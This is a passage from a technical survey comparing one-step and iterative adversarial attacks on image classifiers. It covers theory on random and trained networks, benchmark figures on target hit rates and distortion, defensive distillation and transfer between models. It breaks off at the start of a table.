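The net fall in loss is largest at ε = ‖g‖₁/q, which is just under 10 on this scale. Longer steps reduce the loss less, and a step twice as long doesn't reduce it at all. If q is negative, curvature makes the loss fall faster than the gradient predicts.

An iterative attack that splits the same distance ε into N steps omits a second-order term of about ½(ε/N)²q at each step. These terms add up to about ½ε²q/N, so ten steps give about a tenth of the single-step error. Recomputing the gradient at each step also lets the attack change direction, which this estimate doesn't account for because it assumes a straight path.

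A steep gradient is weak evidence that a boundary is near. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example unless the function is also smooth. Training against one-step attacks can itself produce strong curvature near the images.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their logits are piecewise linear in the input, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and don't capture the jumps in the gradient where a unit switches on or off. For such networks, the useful quantity is how much the gradient differs between the original image and other points the attack can reach.

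### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues justify using one gradient by arguing that the curvature is usually small. They point out that researchers design ReLU and similar units to behave linearly because linear models are easier to train, and tune networks with S-shaped activations to stay mostly where the curve is nearly straight.

Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was that FGSM worked. On MNIST, untargeted FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave an error rate of 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, in which each unit takes the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. They also found that radial basis function networks, which are much less linear, resisted the attack better.

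These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but they do not measure linearity. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, and a step that long can leave the correct class's region even when the loss curves considerably along the way. An error rate also does not show whether a step aimed at a particular class would have reached it.

Carlini and Wagner came closer to a direct measurement. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, then followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9 between logit and position.

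That is good evidence against wild swings between the two images, but weaker evidence that one gradient would have been enough. A function can have a correlation of 0.9 with a straight line and still curve a lot. For example, u² has a correlation of 0.97 with u for u from 0 to 1, yet its slope at the start is zero. Carlini and Wagner also measured along lines that an iterative attack had already found. A one-step attack may move in a different direction, and other logits may curve even where the target's does not.

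### Random networks

The theorems that come closest to proving the hypothesis concern networks with random weights, as they are before training. The first to cover a single step came from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and a single output:

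f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x)

The weight vectors wₗ are random with a length of about 1, each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. The sign of f(x) is the label. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for an input x of length √d, a step along the gradient of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to a constant factor, flips the sign with high probability. Ignoring the constant, this step is 3.6% of the length of x when d is 784 and 1.8% when d is 3,072.

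The proof for smooth activations rests on three estimates:

- The output f(x) is a sum of many random terms with random signs, and the scaling keeps its size at about 1.
- The gradient also has a length of about 1, however many inputs there are.
- The Hessian shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Each unit bends the function only along its own weight vector, and these vectors point in many directions with random signs, so the bends largely cancel.

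A linear function with a value of 1 and a slope of 1 reaches zero after a distance of 1 downhill. Over that distance the network's gradient changes by only about 1/√d, so the network is almost linear and its sign flips in nearly the same place. The approximation holds over any distance much shorter than √d, which includes a distance of 1 when d is large.

Much of this is due to high dimensionality. A random flat boundary through the origin passes close to any fixed point x, because the boundary's normal is a random direction, and a random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to x.

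For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues count the units that switch on or off instead of using second derivatives. The probability that a step of length R switches a given unit is at most R√(2 log d / d) + 1/d, or about 13% for R = 1 and d = 784 inputs. They also point out that an attacker could use the direction Σ aₗwₗ for every input instead of the gradient. Because the same direction works everywhere, computing a second gradient adds little.

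The experiments used 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each. In networks with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the sign in every case when d and k were both above 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but at larger values of d and k.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed number of layers. It splits the change in the gradient into one part per layer and bounds each part. The narrowest layer up to that point determines the bound, because it limits how many independent directions a neighbourhood of x can occupy in later layers. The constants grow exponentially with depth. The result fails for very deep networks because, when the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can be so close to constant that a small change to the input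 never flips the sign of the output.

Both proofs require near-linearity in every direction around x, which is more than a one-step attack uses. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove near-linearity only along the gradient. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. They handle this by noting that the output at x depends on the first layer's weights W only through the product Wx. Given that product, the rest of W is still random, and the gradient step moves almost entirely in directions that involve this remaining part. The method works for any width that grows with d.

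Montanari and Wu also distinguish why adversarial examples exist from why a single gradient step finds them. A known geometric argument shows that if both classes take up a fair share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on it lies near the boundary. This explains only why adversarial examples exist, while near-linearity along the gradient also explains why one step finds them.

Image classifiers are usually convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The earlier proofs do not cover them because their weights are far from independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) established that random convolutional networks have nearby adversarial examples, but it gave no way to find them, and the distance it proved was not the smallest possible. Daniely and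 Mehalel (2026) solved both problems in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, for inputs whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 95%. "Most" in their title refers to most random choices of weights, not to most networks in use.

| Source | Network | Activation | Limits on size |
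|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Smooth | Width less than exponential in d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | ReLU | Width above about d log² d and below about exp(d^0.24) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number of layers | ReLU | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more hidden layers | Almost any | Widths must grow with d |
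| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed number of layers | Smooth | Width must not grow much between layers |

### Networks after training

The cancellations in these proofs depend on random weights, and training changes the weights. The most direct extension to trained networks assumes that these changes are small. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, where training moves the weight vector of each of the m hidden units by at most a constant divided by √m. They proved that one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d still flips the label. Their result applies to every network in that regime, including those trained adversarially.

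To test this, they trained networks to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, shrinking the images to as few as 25 pixels to vary d. All the networks had test errors below 1%, and the shortest gradient step that flipped the label shrank roughly as 1/√d, as predicted. They then adversarially trained networks with PGD, keeping the weights in the lazy regime. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than 5/√d times the length of the image, which is about 18% of the image's length at full resolution.

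Networks became robust again when their weights could move further. At full resolution, with perturbations 20% as long as the image vector, networks whose weight vectors could move slightly more than 25/√m from their starting values resisted PGD completely. The weakness to a single step therefore applies to networks that stay close to their random starting weights, and is much less informative about networks that move far from them.

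The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at these sizes. The width must be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 8.8 million units. If the unspecified constant is 1, the upper limit is about 140 units, and no width satisfies both limits until the input has around three million pixels. The experiments used at most 100,000 units, so they support the prediction outside the range where the proof guarantees it.

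Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, reach a more favourable result for an idealised version of the same regime. They study regression, where the network predicts a number, and prove that stopping training early achieves the best possible error under attack, up to a constant factor. Training until the network fits noisy data exactly makes that error grow without limit. The results of the two papers are compatible because Hou and colleagues hold the number of network inputs fixed while the amount of data grows, and they define the network as the difference of two mirrored halves that cancel at the start. This cancellation removes the random function whose steep gradient Wang and colleagues rely on in their proof. The adversary in Hou and colleagues' analysis picks the worst input within a given distance, so the analysis does not involve a gradient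 attack.

Melamed and colleagues show that if all the training images lie in a flat subspace of pixel space, gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only along that subspace. The weights' components in the other directions keep their random starting values, so the network has a large gradient in directions that no training image used. Real images come fairly close to this condition. In MNIST, 86 of 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change in the unused directions flips the label, but this second theorem requires far more unused directions than hidden units, which limits it to at most three hidden units on 784-pixel images.

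Other work studies the networks that training eventually produces. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs converge to networks that small input changes can fool, even though a robust network that fits the same training labels exists. They construct a single change that works on every training input, a multiple of the sum of the training inputs, each given the sign of its label. Because this change is computed from the training data and not from a gradient at x, the theorem does not show that a one-step attack would find it. For 784-pixel images, the theorem covers training sets of at most about 261 images, though in experiments the same kind of change fooled networks trained on much larger sets. *Feature Averaging* (2024) also studies cases where robust networks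 exist but training does not find them. It attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to learn averages of several useful features, which are easier to disturb than the separate features.

### Signs and several classes

The one-step theorems use a step along the gradient, while targeted FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. For random networks the difference is small. Montanari and Wu show that these entries behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution. For such a gradient, a sign step must be √(π/2) times as long as a gradient step in L2 distance, or about 25% longer, to change a linear function by the same amount.

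A more serious gap is that all these classification theorems cover only two classes. The classifier has a single output whose sign gives the label, so any step that leaves the correct class also reaches the target.

A rough calculation suggests that random weights would be an easy case even with ten classes. Suppose each logit is a random linear function with a weight vector of length 1. These vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the step η(wₜ − wₛ), whose length is about 1.4η, raises zₜ by about η, lowers zₛ by about η and leaves the other logits almost unchanged. The target logit therefore exceeds all the others after a step of constant length.

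In the three-pixel example, the attack failed because the weights of j overlapped strongly with the direction towards t. Trained classifiers are likely to develop such overlaps, since classes like cats and dogs share fur, ears and outlines. A step from "airplane" towards "cat" may raise the logit for "dog" almost as fast as the logit for "cat", or faster.

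## Success rate and distortion on the same models

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared their own attacks with targeted FGSM and an iterative sign attack on the same images and networks. They counted an attack as successful only when the network gave the chosen class. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are small by today's standards, but their results are still the usual reference point because few later tests record how often a one-step attack reaches its target.

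### Reaching the target at any budget

The undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks each had four convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers. The MNIST network classified 99.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 80%. Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with random, easiest and hardest target classes.

For the one-step attack, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target label. For the iterative attack, they fixed the step at 1/256 and searched over ε in the same way. The table gives the target hit rate, then the mean L∞ distortion on the 0 to 1 scale:

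| Dataset and target | One step | Iterative sign attack | Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 100%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.14 | 100%, 0.13 |
| MNIST, random | 42%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.16 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0% | 100%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 99%, 0.015 | 100%, 0.0078 | 100%, 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 1%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.023 | 100%, 0.019 |

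A failure in this table means that no ε worked. At ε = 1, the one-step attack turns nearly every pixel fully black or fully white, so increasing ε further changes nothing. The 42% for random MNIST targets is therefore the highest success rate that the signs of one gradient could achieve on that network, even with ε large enough to ruin the image. In the other 58% of cases, the path set by the first gradient never entered the target region, although the iterative attack reached it every time. A coarse search over ε might have skipped a narrow stretch of the path, but that is unlikely to explain more than a few of the failures.

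The success rates for the three kinds of target also show how many neighbouring regions a one-step attack can find. At 42% against random targets, it could reach on average about 3.8 of the nine wrong digits from an MNIST image. Every image had at least one wrong digit that the attack could produce (100% for the easiest target), and practically every image had at least one that no one-step attack could produce (0% for the hardest). On CIFAR-10 the average was about 4.6 of nine wrong classes, and the attack could produce all nine for only about 1% of images. Someone who used one-step attacks to list the classes that border an image would miss about half of them.

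Some targets are far away for any attack. In Carlini and Wagner's L2 examples, turning a 7 into a 6 required one of the few visible changes. But distance alone does not explain why the one-step attack misses. The iterative attack reached the hardest CIFAR-10 targets with an average distortion of only 0.023, less than six levels on the 0 to 255 scale, while the one-step attack missed 99% of them at every budget.

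It may take very few extra gradients to improve on the one-step attack. With a step of 1/256, a pixel needs at least 49 steps to move by 0.19, the iterative sign attack's mean distortion for random MNIST targets, but only four to move by 0.014, its mean for CIFAR-10. The more elaborate Carlini–Wagner attack ran about ten times slower and lowered these means only to 0.16 and 0.013. On the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, it did slightly worse than the sign attack. Most of the improvement over one step therefore came from recomputing the gradient, and little came from a better loss or optimiser.

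On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a much larger network trained by others, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly:

| Target | One step | Iterative sign attack | Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.004 |
| Random | 2%, 0.064 | 99%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.006 |
| Hardest | 0% | 98%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.01 |

The description of the easiest and hardest targets is inconsistent. The text describes them as chosen from 100 random classes, but the results table has the headings "untargeted" and "least likely". Either way, the first row could show little difference, because 0.004 is about one level on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

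The second row shows the largest gap. The one-step attack reached about 20 of 1,000 random targets, compared with 990 for the iterative attack. With 1,000 classes, far more other classes can outscore the target, which is the obstacle in the three-pixel example. Curvature could also produce these misses. Carlini and Wagner recorded whether an image reached its target but not which label it got instead, so their figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

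### What the mean distortions leave out

The means in these tables cover successes only. For random MNIST targets, the one-step mean of 0.26 comes from the 42% of cases in which one step worked, while the iterative mean of 0.19 comes from all cases, including the difficult ones. The difference between the two means therefore probably understates the gap.

Five invented cases with the same two means show how large the effect can be:

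| Case | Iterative distortion | One-step distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.18 | none works |
| 4 | 0.22 | none works |
| 5 | 0.31 | none works |

The published comparison would be a mean distortion of 0.26 for the one-step attack against 0.19 for the iterative attack, or about 1.4 times as much. On the two cases where both attacks worked, the iterative mean is 0.12, and the one-step attack needs 2.2 times as much. A median that counted each failure as infinite distortion would avoid the problem. By that measure, the one-step attack's median distortion for random MNIST targets is infinite, because it fails more than half the time.

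The easiest targets allow a fairer comparison, since both attacks succeeded on nearly every image. The one-step attack needed 1.6 times the distortion of the iterative attack on MNIST and 1.9 times on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 means are slightly too low for both attacks because the network misclassified about a fifth of the images before any attack, and those images need no change to reach the easiest "wrong" class. Leaving them out would raise both means by about a quarter and hardly affect the ratio.

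The oddest figure is 0.34, for the hardest CIFAR-10 targets. A change of that size is 87 levels per pixel, which is plainly visible. The figure averages only about ten images, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how far away the hardest class usually is.

### Why one step looks worse in L2

Carlini and Wagner did not report L2 distortion for the sign attacks, but the L∞ figures set a ceiling. Since a one-step attack moves almost every pixel by ε, its L2 distance can reach ε√n. For random targets, this compares with their L2 attack as follows:

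| Dataset | One-step mean ε | √n | ε√n | Carlini–Wagner L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 | 28 | 7.3 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 55 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 0.064 | 518 | 33 | 0.96 |

The true one-step distances are shorter because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1. This matters most on MNIST, where the background is black and cannot get darker. If four-fifths of the pixels are black and the attack tries to darken half of those, 40% of all pixels do not change, and the distance falls from 7.3 to about 5.6. This is still more than three times the distance for the L2 attack.

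Using a single gradient does not fully explain the high L2 distortion. The iterative sign attack, also designed for L∞, has an L2 upper bound of 0.19 × 28, or 5.3, on the same MNIST images. An attack that spreads its change evenly over the image will look inefficient when measured in L2, however many gradients it computes.

Ozbulak and colleagues measured the effect of using only the gradient's signs separately from the effect of the number of steps. They ran 1,000 targeted iterative attacks for each of several losses on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, and scaled every step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total. The sign attack needed 116 steps on average to reach its target, compared with 55 for the plain cross-entropy gradient. When they multiplied the signs and the gradient by the same constant, as is usual, the sign attack needed fewer steps, 80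 compared with 114, because taking the sign makes each step larger.

The two steps are equal in size only when measured by the sum of absolute changes, and this choice of measure affects the ratio between their loss reductions. If the loss were linear and the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, a plain gradient step would lower the loss π/2, or about 1.6, times as much as a sign step of the same size. The measured ratio is 2.1. Real gradients are probably more concentrated in a few pixels than a normal distribution would predict, so a sign step, which ignores the sizes of the entries, lowers the loss by even less in comparison.

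### Error rates at a fixed budget

Kurakin and colleagues tested one-step and iterative attacks at four fixed perturbation budgets (ε) on Inception v3 networks they had trained themselves. Both targeted attacks aimed at the least likely class. The table gives the undefended network's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale. Without an attack, accuracy was about 78%.

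| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

At ε = 16 the error rate was 70.5% for the one-step attack and 99.3% for the iterative one. These rates count all misclassifications, including those into classes other than the target. In Carlini and Wagner's test on another copy of Inception v3, the one-step attack never reached the least likely class at any ε. Most of the errors it caused here were therefore probably in classes other than the target. The one-step attack is good at moving an ImageNet photograph out of its own class's region but very poor at moving it into a chosen one.

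The iterative attack lowers accuracy by 7.5 points more than the one-step attack at ε = 2, where it takes only two or three steps, and by almost 22 points more at ε = 4, where it takes five. The one-step attack is no more effective above ε = 4, and it does slightly worse at 16 than at 8. A deeper undefended network gave the same pattern, with accuracies of 33.5%, 30.0%, 30.0% and 31.6% at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The second-order estimate predicts this pattern when curvature counteracts a long step, but an image that passes through a wrong class and back into the right one would have the same effect.

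In the last row, the untargeted iterative attack left the network far more accurate than the targeted version did. This is harder to explain, because the untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class and so should cause more errors. The result also held in a separate test of 1,000 images on four networks at ε = 16, where the untargeted iterative attack caused errors on 73% to 79% of images and the targeted one on 99% or 100%.

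One possible explanation is that weak untargeted gradients round to zero on confidently classified images. The top-five accuracy, which counts how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, fits this explanation. Under the untargeted iterative attack at ε = 16, it was 28.8%, barely above the top-one accuracy of 25.9%, so nearly every image either was still classified correctly or lost the correct class from its top five. Label smoothing, a usual part of Inception v3's training, counts against the explanation because it discourages extreme confidence. Kurakin and colleagues do not establish the cause, but these results are a good reason not to assume that an untargeted attack is always the stronger test.

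### Smaller and more recent tests

Bezirganyan and Sergoyan (2022), in *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, measured both error rate and target hit rate. They attacked an undefended ResNet-18 network with 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, trying all target classes and a range of budgets up to ε = 0.5. These are the averages at each attack's best budget:

| Attack and norm | Error rate | Target hit rate |
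|---|---|---|
| One step, L∞ | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD, L∞ | 90.2% | 100% |
| Auto-PGD, L∞ | 90.0% | 100% |
| One step, L2 | 61.6% | 39.1% |
| PGD, L2 | 89.3% | 99.3% |
| Auto-PGD, L2 | 89.7% | 99.8% |

The one-step attack causes a higher error rate than PGD under an L∞ budget, but it hits the target class far less often. This is the clearest published case of error rate and target hit rate ranking the same attacks in opposite orders.

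The PGD row's hit rate of 100% and error rate of about 90% make sense if the ten targets included each image's correct class, which an attack can hit without causing an error. If all the targets were wrong classes, every hit would be an error. Including the correct class would also inflate the one-step hit rate of 55.2%. If one step succeeded on nearly all the correct-class targets, it hit roughly half of the wrong classes.

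That figure is close to the 51% in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 test. However, Carlini and Wagner chose the best ε for each image, while Bezirganyan and Sergoyan applied each ε to all images, which gives the one-step attack fewer chances to succeed. The ResNet-18 may therefore have been slightly easier to move to a target class with one gradient step than the older network, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

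The one-step hit rate did not rise steadily with ε. Bezirganyan and Sergoyan suggest that a long step overshoots the target region. PGD caused errors on about 90% of images even at very small budgets, with changes that were hardly visible. The one-step attack needed easily visible changes to reach an error rate of 80%. PGD was slower, however, taking 50 seconds compared with 0.7 seconds for the one-step attack.

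The L1 results show why using equal numerical budgets can be misleading when comparing norms. With the same budgets, the network's error rate was 8% to 9% under all three attacks, about the same as with no attack. An L1 budget of 0.5 limits the sum of the changes to all 3,072 pixel values, so it allows almost no change, while an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows every pixel value to change by half its range.

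Such direct comparisons have become rare. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), which attacks the software that robots use to map their surroundings, leaves FGSM out of its targeted tests on the grounds that a single gradient step is too weak. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) defines targeted attacks but runs only untargeted versions of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

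Two studies from late 2026 still run FGSM beside PGD on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but both report accuracy rather than how often the attacks reach a target class. Their settings show how much the comparison depends on the iterative attack's step size. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses 20 PGD steps of 0.01 at budgets up to ε = 0.30 on an MNIST network. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.20 in total, so unless PGD starts from a random point, it cannot use the whole of the largest budget, while FGSM can in a single step. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) avoids this by setting each of T steps to 2.5ε/T, so that they total 2.5 times the budget. It also measures accuracy at 41 budgets on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10, which gives a full curve for each dataset.

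In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how much more distortion an attack needs to force a particular class than to cause any error. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and attacked networks at each size, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. Targeted attacks needed only modestly more L2 distortion than untargeted ones, and the difference was smaller for larger images.

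Whether the older figures agree with this depends on the measure. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a random target needed 1.3 times the L2 distortion of the easiest one on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. But the extra distortion per pixel, as a root mean square, fell from about 0.014 on MNIST to 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet. Those datasets also differ in content and number of classes, so the resized photographs are better evidence on image size. By either measure, random targets on ImageNet are close to the original image. The one-step attack's 2% hit rate there is due much more to its poor direction than to the distance it has to cover.

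### How researchers rank attacks now

*AttackBench* is the largest recent comparison of gradient attacks. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. It reports a total of 815 experiments, although the 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet add up to 650. All the attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success, and each attack may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

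The ranking rests on a score called optimality, which compares an attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on ordinary images, and let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the best results bring accuracy to zero. If A is the area under an attack's curve of accuracy against budget, up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve, then

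optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

In effect, an attack gets credit for each image according to how far below ε₀ it succeeds. Suppose the smallest known changes for three correctly classified images are 1, 2 and 4 levels, so ε₀ is 4. The best possible credit is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. An attack that needs 2, 4 and 6 levels gets 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, so its optimality is 2/5, or 40%.

FGSM gets the same kind of help here as in Carlini and Wagner's test. *AttackBench* searches for the smallest ε that works, starting at 1/255 under the L∞ norm, doubling or halving it until it has a bracket, and then narrowing that down. The following scores are for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet:

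| Attack, L∞ | Success at any ε | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, all five libraries | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| PGD, lowest to highest of five libraries | 100% | 77.4% to 96.9% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, original code | 100% | 99.5% |

FGSM had a success rate of 99.8%, nearly as high as any other attack's, but the images it found were much farther from the originals than they had to be. Its optimality score, averaged over all five CIFAR-10 networks, was 62.9%, among the five lowest for L∞. Targeted Auto-PGD had the highest score, 97.6%.

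The L2 results help separate the effect of using a single gradient from the effect of using the wrong norm. The L2 version of the one-step attack scored at most 45.5% on the undefended network, while the best L2 attacks scored 98.9%. One step therefore remains far from the smallest adversarial change even when both the attack and the score use L2.

FGSM's one advantage in this table is that five libraries gave exactly the same score for it, because its only setting is ε, which the benchmark fixes. PGD has a step size, a number of steps and a starting point, and its score on the same network varied by almost 20 points between libraries. For Auto-PGD under the L1 norm, the average over the CIFAR-10 networks fell from about 91% with the original code to 26% in one library. *AttackBench* traces much of that drop to a default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes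 before the search could reach smaller budgets. A published gap between FGSM and "PGD" can therefore be due as much to the software as to the number of gradients. In the tests described here, a badly set iterative attack would usually make the one-step attack look better than it is.

### When an attack fails

The paper with Carlini and Wagner's comparison also contains the standard example of an attack failing for reasons unrelated to the decision boundary. The example involves defensive distillation, a training method that earlier work had credited with cutting attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

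The method works as follows:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, which makes its probabilities less extreme.
2. Use that network's probabilities as labels for the training images.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those labels, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The last step leaves the logits about T times as large as usual. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits this large, the probabilities of the wrong classes often round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The formula for targeted cross-entropy still gives a strong gradient, but software that computes the probability and then takes its logarithm can lose it.

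Every earlier attack that Carlini and Wagner tried, including FGSM, failed on the distilled networks. Their own attacks, which work on the logits directly, succeeded on every image. For random MNIST targets, the mean L∞ distortion was 0.18, compared with 0.16 on the undefended network, so the target regions were almost as close as they were without distillation. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distortion rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a larger change but still a small distance.

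Rounding only partly explains why FGSM failed on the distilled networks. The attack still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax, which should restore the gradient, and they could not explain why. Had they tested these networks only with one-step attacks, even with this correction, they would have concluded that there were no adversarial images nearby.

A failed attack, one-step or iterative, therefore does not show that no adversarial image exists. Only a mathematical proof about the particular network can rule out every adversarial image within a perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner noted that such proofs were much harder to obtain and that all attempts until then had relied on approximations. The optimality score has the same limit because it compares each attack with the best result among the attacks tested, not with the true minimum distance. Even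 by that comparison, no attack in *AttackBench* averaged 100%, so each missed at least one closer adversarial image that another attack found.

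## Whether the attacks carry over to other models

Researchers can also probe one model with attacked images computed entirely on another, the source. If the probed model also misclassifies an attacked image, it has a decision boundary somewhere between the original and that image. If it assigns the chosen class, the image lies in its region for that class. A failed transfer is less informative, because the probed model's boundary may lie only slightly farther along the same path. Researchers also use transfer to expose gradient masking, since the attack does not need the probed model's gradient.

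Any model will fail if the change is large enough, so transfer rates need to be compared with the effect of random noise. Liu and colleagues added noise with a root mean square of about 24, on the 0 to 255 scale, to their 100 ImageNet photographs, and their five networks still classified 67% to 86% of them correctly. When an untargeted iterative attack on a different network made changes of about the same size, accuracy was 5% to 39%. The direction of the change therefore affects accuracy on the second network as well as on the source.

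### Four Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks on four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with another activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images with ε = 16. To calculate the transfer rate, they kept only the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and counted how many of these the second network also got wrong. These are the results between the two copies of Inception v3:

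| Attack | Error rate on source | Transfer rate | Error rate on second copy, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice against an unknown model. They suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the source model by exploiting details of its weights that other networks do not share.

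The attacks with transfer rates of 56% and 13% differ in both number of steps and aim. FGSM and the basic iterative method have the same aim, and their rates differ by 10 points. The two iterative attacks use the same step size and number of steps but have different aims, and their rates differ by 33 points. Most of the 43-point gap therefore comes from aiming at the least likely class. A one-step attack aimed at that class would complete the comparison, but Kurakin and colleagues did not include one in their transfer tests.

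Counting only the images that fooled the source network also favours FGSM. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and these are probably the ones closest to a boundary, which are easy to push over the second network's boundary too. The basic iterative method also fools the source on harder images, which lower its transfer rate. Over all 1,000 images, the error rates are almost equal, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for the basic iterative method. The networks get about 22% of images wrong without any attack, so FGSM added about 30 percentage points of error, the basic iterative method 29 and the least-likely attack only 10.

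FGSM does somewhat better on the other pairs of networks. Averaged over all twelve combinations of source and second network, its transfer rate is 54%, compared with 39% for the basic iterative method. Its lead shrinks from 15 points to about 5 when all images are counted, with error rates of 51% and 46%. FGSM also pushes the correct class out of the second network's top five predictions more often, on 28% of images compared with 17% between the two copies of Inception v3.

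Some of FGSM's remaining lead may come from its larger L2 distortion at the same ε, because larger changes transfer better. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that transferred rose by more than 20%, although the number that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests come closer to a fair comparison because they matched the attacks by root mean square distortion, at about 23. They also included attacks that failed on the source network. Averaged over the twenty combinations of source and second network, the error rate on the second network was 82% for a single step along the normalised gradient, 80% for 100 steps with Adam and 74% for a single sign step. With distortion held constant, the number of steps made little difference.

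Much smaller changes hardly transferred. Iterative changes with a root mean square of about 1.3 still fooled the source network on every image, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. The networks' boundaries seem to have similar overall shapes but differ in detail. If an iterative attack finds the nearest point on one network's boundary, poor transfer to other networks does not make that measurement wrong.

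### Keeping the chosen label

A targeted image can cause an error on the second network without getting the chosen label there. Liu and colleagues were the first to measure how often the label itself carries over on ImageNet. They picked a target for each photograph by hand, far in meaning from the correct class, and measured the target hit rate:

| Attack | Hit rate on source networks | Hit rate on a network not used in the attack |
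|---|---|---|
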